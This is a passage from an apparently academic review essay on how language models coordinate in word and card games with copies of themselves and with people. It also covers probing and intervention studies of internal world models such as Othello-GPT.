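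A simple strategy explains why copies have an advantage here. Cazalets and Dambre found that the models tended to choose words whose vectors were near the average of the last two words' vectors. If two players had identical vectors and always chose the unused word nearest that average, they would say the same word in the second round and win. GPT-4 Turbo didn't follow this strategy exactly, since it needed 3.35 rounds on average when paired with itself. But the strategy works better the more similar the players' vectors are, and it doesn't require either player to think about the other.

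The card game Hanabi gave a different result. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other a limited number of hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had two models play in teams of copies and in mixed teams. Teams of xAI's Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between.

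Older programs that learned Hanabi by playing against themselves score about 24 in two-player self-play but, unlike the language models, do far worse with unfamiliar partners. This is probably because they invent their own conventions for what a hint means. Language models have presumably read the conventions that people use, so two of them are more likely to agree on a hint's meaning. If so, their success with new partners comes partly from rules learned in pre-training. Ramesh and colleagues call their finding preliminary, since it covers only two models and no team included more than one copy of the stronger one.

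### Choosing the same answer without talking

Players sometimes have to give the same answer without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people are surprisingly good at this. For example, two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often both say 1, 50 or 100. Such an answer is called a focal point or Schelling point. A player can find one by thinking about what others will expect, but two players with the same habits may also give the same answer by accident.

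The blog post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a small experiment with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The instructions explained the scoring. All five chose 7 as a number between 1 and 10, and four chose Springfield as a minor town in the USA. They coordinated less well on some other prompts, such as the one asking for an AI model, to which Grok 4 answered "Grok".

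GPT-5 had the best average, 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible 4. The average over all five models was 1.72, so on average, two models gave the same answer about 43% of the time.

One commenter on the post objected that this was shared bias rather than coordination, with the models repeating common patterns from their training data instead of thinking about each other. The post's author disagreed and quoted Claude's written reasoning about the island. Claude had described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "schelling point answer", although the instructions never used the term.

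The quotation shows that Claude represented the game correctly, but not that this changed its answer. Claude might have named the same island if someone had simply asked for one. The author's best example is probably "A minor lake", to which all five models replied "pond". The author thought "pond" was an unnatural answer that the models could only have reached by trying to match. But to know how natural it is for a model, we would have to ask the same question when the models have no reason to match. The author agreed that this baseline would be useful.

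A calculation shows how much agreement can arise without any attempt to match. Suppose that two players, asked for an island, each say one of three islands with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that neither knows the other exists. The chance that they agree is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Five such players would average 4 × 0.38 = 1.52 matches each, not far below the 1.72 that the models achieved while trying to match. So we can't tell from a score of 1.72 whether the models were coordinating. The example doesn't prove that they weren't, because its probabilities are invented.

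If both players knew which island was the favourite and wanted to match, they would both choose it every time. Coordination should therefore make answers more concentrated than they are when players aren't trying to match, and researchers need to measure that increase.

### The same questions with and without a partner

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured this increase by giving language models 28 multiple-choice questions from an older study of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models answered under three instructions. In "pick", the player just chooses an option. In "guess", the player tries to guess a partner's choice. In "coordinate", both players earn points only if they choose the same option.

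To score agreement, they used the chance that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If n players answer and m₁ choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, this is

CI = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

If 100 players split 50, 30 and 20, the probability that two different players picked at random chose the same option is 0.37, close to the 0.38 above. Multiplying this probability by the number of options gives a score that is about 1 when everyone chooses at random. With five options, the maximum score is 5.

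| City and players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People who were just picking agreed little more than chance would predict. When they had to coordinate, their scores rose by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham. The models agreed far more than people did before anyone mentioned a partner, and then improved by only 8% to 13%. Most of the models' agreement was therefore already present in the first column, as the commenter's shared-bias explanation predicts. The last column alone would make the models look at least as good at coordinating as people.

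One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. Two people agreed about 29% of the time when picking and about 87% of the time when coordinating, because nearly everyone chose money when coordinating. The models agreed about 56% of the time when picking and 54% when coordinating, and their most common answer when coordinating was chocolate.

More written reasoning didn't help either. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with an adjustable amount of reasoning, sometimes wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had presented each question's options in three random orders, so its partner often had a different first option. A player trying to work out its partner's choice would avoid this strategy if it knew the order might differ. But the prompt didn't mention the shuffling, and choosing the first option would be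 sensible if both players saw the same order.

Aharon and colleagues raised the Qwen models' scores by telling them to answer as people from Amsterdam would. Agreement in the "coordinate" condition rose from 1.92 to 2.80, but it rose more in the "pick" condition, from 1.77 to 2.98. The instruction seems to have narrowed the models' answers whether or not they had a partner.

The models in the table date from 2024. The newer reasoning models in *Can LLMs Coordinate?* may be better at adjusting to a partner, but their score isn't evidence of that without the same control.

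Clue-giving games could have a control too. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes a cooperative word game in which the clue-giver chooses from a short fixed list. With so few possible clues, researchers can calculate exactly which clues a player would give if it chose at random, chose the clue that best fits the target, or chose the clue most likely to lead a listener to the target. Suppose the target is LION and BEAR is also on the board. "Animal" might fit both words with strength 0.9, while "mane" fits LION with strength 0.7 and BEAR with 0.1. A player who considers only fit would say "animal", but a listener who picks words in proportion to their fit would then choose LION half the time. "Mane" would lead the same listener to LION 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%, of the time. Researchers can use choices like these to tell whether a player is only associating words or also considering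 its partner, which they can't tell from the score in an ordinary game of Codenames.

### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models often agree even on answers to questions about invented concepts. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to make up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and write multiple-choice questions about them, marking one of four options as correct. Models then answered the questions without any information about the concepts. Random guessing would have matched the marked option 25% of the time, but the models chose it 54% of the time. They chose it most often when the question was written by the same model or one from the same family.

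In another version, the model first wrote a paragraph explaining its invented concept and then wrote a question based on that paragraph. The answering models never saw the paragraph, yet they were right 86% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the questions contain clues to their answers. The longest option is often correct in multiple-choice tests, and for most models it was correct in more than half the questions they based on a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would have produced lower scores than the models', as would choosing the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as a free-standing answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried 340 of the questions themselves, looking for clues in the wording, and did much worse than the models, so they mostly missed whatever signals the models were using.

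This makes it harder to interpret games between different models. A clue from GPT-4o might help Claude partly because both models have associations that people lack, and a good score wouldn't show whether this had happened. Zhou and colleagues also found that older models, including the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, couldn't do the task. Small recent models with only pre-training could, so instruction tuning isn't necessary. Overlap in recent training text is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

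Success still takes more than mimicry, because the answering model has to read a new question and compare its options. A good score may depend on noticing which option best fits the invented term, which could involve some functional understanding of the words in the question. The experiment shows that agreement between models doesn't prove they share knowledge about the world, since the concepts were made up.

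### Games in which it hurts to be alike

If players succeed because they are alike, they should struggle when the game rewards them for being different. Parikh and Ghosal (2026), in *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*, tested this with a spoken party game called Connections, unrelated to the newspaper puzzle. A setter thinks of a secret word and reveals its first letter. One guesser gives a clue to any word that starts with the revealed letters, and the other guesser tries to name it. A correct guess earns another letter unless the setter also names the word, which blocks the clue. The best clues are ones that a teammate will understand and the setter won't. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the rules of a board game, Decrypto, that rewards the same kind of clue but has an eavesdropper in place of the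 setter.

All three players were GPT-4o, and they used 1,575 clues across 19 secret words. The setter blocked 46% of the clues, the other guesser got 47% wrong, and only 7% succeeded. If the setter and the guesser had each understood 46% of the clues independently, the guesser alone would have understood about 25% of them (0.46 × 0.54). In fact, the guesser understood only 12% of the clues that the setter missed.

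Some of this would happen with people too, because an obscure clue is hard for everybody. But people can use things a friend knows and the setter doesn't, such as which sport they played at school. Three copies of GPT-4o with no history together have no such knowledge, so the clue-giver has almost no way to give a clue that its teammate will understand and the setter won't. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4o can take a partner's knowledge into account.

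*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used simpler games, without words. Two copies of a model were told that they were playing against the same model, and each chose an action once without communicating. In some games both gained by choosing the same action, and in others by choosing different ones. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of a standard game-theoretic solution in which the players don't coordinate.

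Many of the 11 small open models did well when they had to match. When they had to differ, several scored below −0.5, including Google's Gemma 3 12B. The same bias toward one action that helps copies match causes this failure. If each copy chooses action A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% if each chooses A half the time, but only 18% if each chooses A 90% of the time.

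The two leading models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different actions. Shared bias can't explain this, because two players with the same probabilities and only two actions can't differ more than half the time. The models must have used something that distinguished them, most likely the fact that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. A model could then reason that both will gain if Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second, and that a copy of itself will probably reach the same conclusion.

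To follow such a plan, a player has to consider what its partner will do, and the small models apparently didn't. A model's easiest partner to predict is still a copy of itself, because it only has to work out what it would do as Player 2.

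## Models paired with people

People are harder for a model to predict than copies of itself. Models and people share a lot of vocabulary and knowledge because people wrote most of the text that models learn from. But no person has read trillions of tokens, and people's associations also come from what they have seen and done and where they grew up. A private code, like the word-vector clue "Perry, 2" for MEXICO and BERRY, doesn't work with a human partner.

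If a model plays well with people, similar training can't be the main reason. The model could still be relying on word associations, since it learned them from human writing. Poor play with people is harder to interpret, because either player could be responsible, or the two might be badly matched.

### Fifty rounds of tangrams

A tangram is a figure made of simple geometric shapes. Many tangrams look vaguely like people or animals, but they have no agreed names, so players have to make up their own. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of students, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and pairs with one of each. They used GPT-5 as it was in October 2025, with little written reasoning.

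Both players saw the same ten figures. The director described one and the matcher tried to pick it. Then both found out which figure the director had meant. They swapped roles every round and played 50 rounds in five blocks, with each figure coming up once per block. The students weren't told whether their partner was a person.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
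| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |

Random guessing would have scored 10%. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions were analogies, such as calling a figure "the ice skater", compared with only 5% in model pairs. The rest of the model pairs' descriptions were about the shapes and their positions, or mixed shapes with analogies.

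Jones and colleagues also measured how much of a description the pair reused from the previous block:

overlap = words in both descriptions / words in either description

By the last block, the word overlap between a pair's earlier and later descriptions of a figure was 0.43 for human pairs, 0.3 for mixed pairs and about twice the human value for model pairs. The measure underrates people, because shortening a description lowers the overlap even when the label stays the same. If a pair goes from "ice skater with one leg out" to "ice skater", the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, although both players have settled on a name for the figure.

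The mixed pairs' accuracy rose by about 16 points, compared with 12 for human pairs, though human pairs had less room to improve. The mixed pairs started 27 points behind and finished about 23 points behind. People often proposed short labels that GPT-5 didn't adopt. In most kinds of pairing, directors stayed closer to an earlier description if it had worked. GPT-5 did this when its partner was a copy of itself, but there was no clear sign of it when GPT-5 described figures to a person.

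### What a humanlike prompt fixed

Long geometric descriptions are tiring to read and hard to remember, so GPT-5's style might have caused the failure. In a second experiment with 142 new participants, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, to be very brief and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. With this prompt, a description might start as "leaping dancer" with details of the head, arm and leg, and later become just "leaping dancer".

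With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and about half were analogies. GPT-5 also kept closer to descriptions that had worked. Participants rated it as a better partner, and 59% of them thought it was a person, compared with 12% under the original prompt.

When GPT-5 played with people, the refined prompt improved accuracy only slightly, leaving it well below that of human pairs. The overlap in wording was also lower than in human pairs, and its small increase from the original prompt could have been due to chance. Yet two copies of GPT-5 using the refined prompt were brief and very accurate. This isn't an independent test, because the researchers had used games between copies to refine the prompt, but it does show that GPT-5 can play well with short descriptions. Its long descriptions therefore can't be the whole reason for its trouble with people.

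### Whether the copies already agreed

The copies of GPT-5 began 25 points below human pairs, then jumped to 86% in the second block. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies formed real conventions during the game. Two programs with identical word vectors play perfectly from the first move, so the copies should have started well too if they had succeeded only because they already agreed on how to describe the figures.

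The jump in accuracy after the first block suggests that prior agreement isn't the whole explanation, but a player could improve this much without thinking about its partner. After the first block, both copies knew which figure each description had meant. A director that remembered the conversation perfectly could repeat the old description word for word, and the matcher could look up which figure it had gone with. Such a pair would make almost no mistakes from the second block on. The copies reused most of their words and hardly shortened their descriptions, as we would expect if they used this strategy.

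The overlap in wording is also weak evidence of a convention because players can share wording without having developed it together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with recordings of 42 human pairs in a similar tangram game. They then made artificial pairs by matching rounds from different pairs in which players described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. The two speakers in an artificial pair had never played together, so anything they shared came from the task or from earlier habits.

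In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used. This almost never happened in artificial pairs, made up of people who had not played together. For pairs of GPT-5 copies, the figure was about 98% whether or not the two had played together.

This control can't rule out that the copies also formed some conventions. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and turns that long nearly always contain a shared expression. The measure was therefore already near its maximum, and playing together could hardly raise it. The GPT-5 pairs also had less time to form conventions, since each game stopped as soon as a director gave away the answer's label.

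Copies of GPT-5 can also start well. They succeeded in 96% of their first 20 rounds in Wang and colleagues' game, which used coloured figures, let the matcher ask questions and allowed GPT-5 much more reasoning than the other study did. The low start in the other study may therefore reflect GPT-5's difficulty with those figures more than how much two copies have in common.

### Baskets and GPT-5.2

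*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly newer model, GPT-5.2, with pictures of baskets. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 16 and put them in the same order. The players could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds.

| Director | Matcher | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round |
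|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | under 80% | −1.1 points |

Only the human pairs improved. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, it kept adding unnecessary new words to its descriptions, and some people who had asked clarifying questions gave up. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground, the knowledge that partners know they share.

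That conclusion may be too strong, because GPT-5.2 played with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. Accuracy fell partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes lost track of the list and described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. In a few extra games between copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, accuracy was between 83% and 100% in every round. However, there were only one or two games at each setting, and no people played with the reasoning version.

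Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model was directing. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy never rose above 62.5%. These results also come from one or two games each, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 has trouble with unfamiliar partners in general, not only with people.

### Meeting at the same word

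The gap is smaller in games without pictures. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play the game in which two players each say a word and try to end up saying the same one. Their partner was either GPT-4o or another person, and the software didn't always identify the partner truthfully.

People paired with GPT-4o met within 16 rounds in 72% of games, and people paired with each other did so in 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. But successful games took longer with GPT-4o, averaging 8.4 rounds compared with 6.4 between two people. What players were told about their partner made no clear difference, so prejudice against machines doesn't explain the slower games.

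One of the games suggests what does:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sunshine | stairs | step | dark | loft | hatch | door |
| GPT-4o | cellar | rays | basement | ladder | shadow | attic | door |

In the second round, the person moved from "sunshine" towards "cellar" and said "stairs", while GPT-4o moved from "cellar" towards "sunshine" and said "rays". They passed each other, as players in the naming game do when each switches to the other's letter. This happened again in the fourth and fifth rounds. In the sixth, the person stayed near "loft" with "hatch" and GPT-4o moved closer with "attic". Both gave the same word in the seventh round.

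Cazalets and colleagues found a similar pattern across the games. People chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o moves towards its partner more than a person would, and that people notice this and adapt by waiting for it to do so. Some of the delay may also arise simply because GPT-4o uses some words more or less often than people do.

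The number of rounds a pair needs isn't a good measure of how well it understands words. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study needed about half as many rounds as two people did in this one, but that doesn't show that people understand words less well.

### Decrypto

In Decrypto, players have to keep track of what two different listeners know. *The Decrypto Benchmark* calls the players Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice and Bob both see four numbered keywords, such as:

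1. star
2. jazz
3. thunder
4. plane

Each turn, Alice gets a secret code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both try to guess the code, but Eve can't see the keywords. Everyone then learns the code, so Eve gradually finds out what sort of hint goes with each number. Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if neither happens in eight turns.

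The researchers recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against a Llama model as Eve. They then replayed the games with the same human hints, but with a program playing Bob. The table shows Bob's errors as a share of the turns played.

| Player in Bob's place | Turns wrong | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| The original person | 16% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 19% | 17% |
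| GPT-4o | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 3% |
| GloVe word vectors | 65% | 0% |

Claude came close to the human players at interpreting human hints, but the other models didn't. The replay favours the original players because Alice could adjust her hints to her partner's mistakes, but not to those of the model that replaced her partner. Ten games are also too few to measure win rates well.

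The models could follow human hints better than these results suggest. Playing as Eve, DeepSeek R1 made 15 of 20 possible interceptions and Claude made 14. To intercept a code, they had to infer what the hints for each number had in common without seeing the keywords. Association explains only part of their success, since GloVe made 9 interceptions.

Models playing Alice were much worse at judging what Eve knew. When asked to predict Eve's guess, all but Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. The models made this mistake even on the first turn, when Eve has seen no hints and has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords didn't help. A model that really expected Eve to guess the code should also have chosen different hints.

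This is a failure to account for what a listener knows, not a failure to understand "jazz" or "bass". That skill also matters for choosing a clue that a particular partner will follow. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the replay with newer ones.

### Reading more into a hint than it says

People often take a hint to mean more than its literal content. In the earlier example with LION and BEAR, a guesser who hears "animal" may wonder why the clue wasn't "mane". Researchers can measure how much difference such inferences could make in the card game Hanabi, because they can calculate exactly what a hint's literal content implies.

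Suppose the hints tell you only that a card in your hand is red. From the cards you can see, it is equally likely to be any of four red cards, only one of which you can safely play. Taken literally, the hints give you a 75% chance of failing if you play it. But your partner had a limited number of hints and spent one on this card, probably because it is safe. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare the two rates over many plays:

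convention gap = failure rate expected from the literal hints − actual failure rate

In games between people, the expected rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. The gap was 16 points when people played with a computer partner and −0.6 points when programs played each other. These programs follow fixed rules and aren't language models, so the last figure isn't evidence about GPT-5 or Claude.

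The games between people and programs show how much a player's success depends on the partner. People took similar literal risks with all three programs. They failed 14% of the time with a program that chose its hints to prompt a particular action, but 34% of the time with one that simply gave new information. The difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with both programs. People failed more often with the second program because its hints contained less for them to find, not because they had become worse at understanding hints.

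The researchers also paired some language models with a program that treats hints as signals to play a card. When GPT-5.4 gave the hints, 19% of the program's plays failed, whereas the literal content of the hints implied that 43% would. So GPT-5.4's hints conveyed more than their literal content, perhaps because it tended to point out playable cards. GPT-5.4 itself hardly ever relied on such signals. Nearly all the cards it played were certain to be safe, and it played fewer than half as many as its partner. It may have been able to infer more from the hints, but it played too cautiously to show this.

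### Different habits or missing understanding

When a model and a person fail as partners, the model may lack something people use to understand one another, or the two may be competent players with different habits. *Strategy and structure in Codenames*, which compares human players with GPT-4, partly supports both explanations. It finds that people and GPT-4 use the same overall strategy, judging how closely pairs of words are related, but make different moves because they relate concepts differently. Human clue-givers also respond to the particular structure of the game, and GPT-4 doesn't.

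The shared strategy, judging how closely words are related, is much like association. If people also play Codenames largely this way, sceptics can't use signs of association in a model's play to distinguish it from a person who understands the words.

People with different habits can misunderstand each other too. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* describes 794 games in which 153 people played a two-player version of Codenames in English. They won only 199. The boards used unusually abstract and ambiguous words, and some of the losses may have been abandoned games. Still, the players had passed a test on the rules and could explain their clues in English, so losing a game with a stranger is poor evidence that someone doesn't understand words.

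The players' backgrounds also helped predict what they would do. A program that predicted whether a guesser would understand a clue scored 0.57 without data on the players' personalities and up to 0.67 with it. Random guessing scored 0.50. Giving the program only the players' age, country and whether English was their first language didn't help on this task. The results suggest that people's clues depend on who they are, but don't measure how much worse people do with a partner from another culture.

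If clashing habits are the problem, mixed pairs should do better when neither player starts with any habits. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues tested something close to this in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025). People and Llama 3 70B learned made-up words for coloured shapes, such as "watopo", and could change them as they played. The matcher chose from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Human pairs improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Mixed pairs reached about 66%, lower than the other pairs, but their score was apparently still rising. They ended up with words more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs.

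The software helped Llama by keeping an up-to-date list of its words in the prompt. But the result shows that a person and a model can build a vocabulary together, and that the person's preferences can shape it.

Different habits don't fully explain the tangram results. The mixed pairs began at 54%, but two copies of GPT-5, which have exactly the same habits, began at only 56%. GPT-5 was probably bad at describing or recognising these figures with any partner. The important difference is that the copies then learned quickly from feedback and the mixed pairs didn't. A competent player whose partner calls a figure "the ice skater" only has to remember which figure the partner meant and use the same name next time, even if it doesn't see the resemblance.

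GPT-5's slow progress with people is therefore evidence that it is poor at one part of functional understanding, choosing and interpreting words with a particular partner in mind. It is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-5 understands the word "skater". It is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which none of these studies tested.

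A useful control would pair people from very different cultures for the same 50 rounds of tangrams. If they also stalled at around 70%, GPT-5's result would look like an ordinary difficulty between strangers. If they caught up with the other human pairs after a block or two, different habits alone would not explain why GPT-5 didn't.

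## What is found inside models while they play

A player's moves are usually the only evidence of how it chose them. We can't tell from GPT-5's moves in the tangram game whether it registered its partner's names for the figures and ignored them, or never registered them. Researchers can sometimes answer such questions by looking inside the network. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Anyone running the model can record these numbers, or change them before the model produces its next word or move.

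### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For example, researchers can record a network's activations during thousands of board games, along with what was on each square. They then train the probe to predict what is on a square from the activations alone, and test it on other games. If it does well, the activations contain information about the board.

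This doesn't show that the network uses the information. Even a network with random weights passes on traces of its input, and a probe may pick those up. *Agentic Large Language Models* also warns that nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, might compute the board from a list of moves rather than find it already computed in the network.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations so that they represent a different piece on the square, then let the network finish computing its move. If it now plays as though the new piece were there, that part of its internal state helps to determine its moves. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because a probe shows only a correlation. But large changes can disrupt any network, so the new move has to be right for the altered board, not just different.

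### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of discs that may have flipped several times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a string of up to 60 arbitrary symbols, each standing for the square where a player placed a disc. The network was given no board or rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter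 of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games that weren't in its training data, so its accuracy didn't come from memorizing whole games.

At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% in an untrained network, so most of the information about the board came from training. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% at every layer.

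Li and colleagues then edited the network's activations to change the colour of a single disc, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 altered boards that legal play can't produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for these boards from its training games, so this is good evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the board.

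The linear probe had failed because it was looking for the wrong thing. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network doesn't represent discs as black or white, but as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then a disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

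colour = m × t

A weighted sum can't reproduce this product, so a linear probe can miss the colour even when m and t are both easy to read. A linear probe worked when the researchers looked for m instead, and they could control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. A linear probe is too simple to work out the board by itself, so this result largely answers the worry that the nonlinear probe had done so.

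Figures in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) imply that one could predict about 80% of the board's squares correctly by remembering where players placed discs and ignoring every flip. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below that baseline. A nonlinear probe scored 89.2%, which is only 45% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. But the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6%, or 92% of the way, so the strongest evidence for an internal board comes from the later probing study.

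The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. A sceptic would also expect this similarity, because the models learned from the same games.

### Whether the board carries over to new tasks

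A network can predict well without learning the principle behind what it predicts. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the orbits and applied to other problems too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether networks learn such underlying principles. They give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and look at how it fills in the rest. If the network has learned the underlying structure, it should use that structure to fill in the missing data.

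They first trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were nearly perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which depends on two masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The network's predictions of force were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the formulas, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

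For Othello, the researchers gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relied on the board would give those games the same label. It should also treat different boards differently. The table gives the scores for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, where 1 is perfect:

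| Earlier training | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning Othello hadn't helped the transformer treat identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart. A likely reason, Vafa and colleagues found, is that the networks tended to lump together boards that allow exactly the same next moves, even when several discs differ. When the researchers trained a network to draw the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the correct set of legal moves. A network trained only to predict the next move gains little from representing discs that don't affect that move.

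The test is strict, because a network might represent both the board and the order of the moves, and nothing in the new task indicates that only the board matters. Even so, networks that scored higher on the test were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as determining whether black or white has more discs.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain the failure with planets. It argues that a transformer's inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends to learn, influence which model of the world it ends up with. If so, Vafa and colleagues' result reflects how they built and trained their network, and doesn't show that learning by prediction can never lead to Newtonian mechanics.

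The Othello findings are consistent with each other. Othello-GPT's internal state affects its moves as a board should, but a network that has this information can't necessarily use it for every purpose. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a related distinction between applying a representation already acquired and being able to acquire new ones. The interventions are evidence only of the first. An internal board may not be enough for Othello-GPT to cope with a new rule, since GPT-4 could usually say where the swapped chess pieces stood and still misjudged their moves.

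The internal board may also be made up of many separate parts. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that earlier work found Othello-GPT's model of the game to be fragmented, and Vafa and colleagues cite the same work as finding a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. This resembles the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe in language models.

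### From discs to words

Othello-GPT does not process words, so similar interventions need to be tried on language models. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model trained by reward to play a board game. The researchers took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. While the model was choosing a move on one board, they replaced its activations with those from the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the swap and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The late activations determine the move, but they may contain only a move the model has already chosen, so this is weaker evidence of an internal board than the changes to single discs in Othello-GPT.

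A question about cities gives better evidence on association. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. A model could get this right in one step, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, or in two, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

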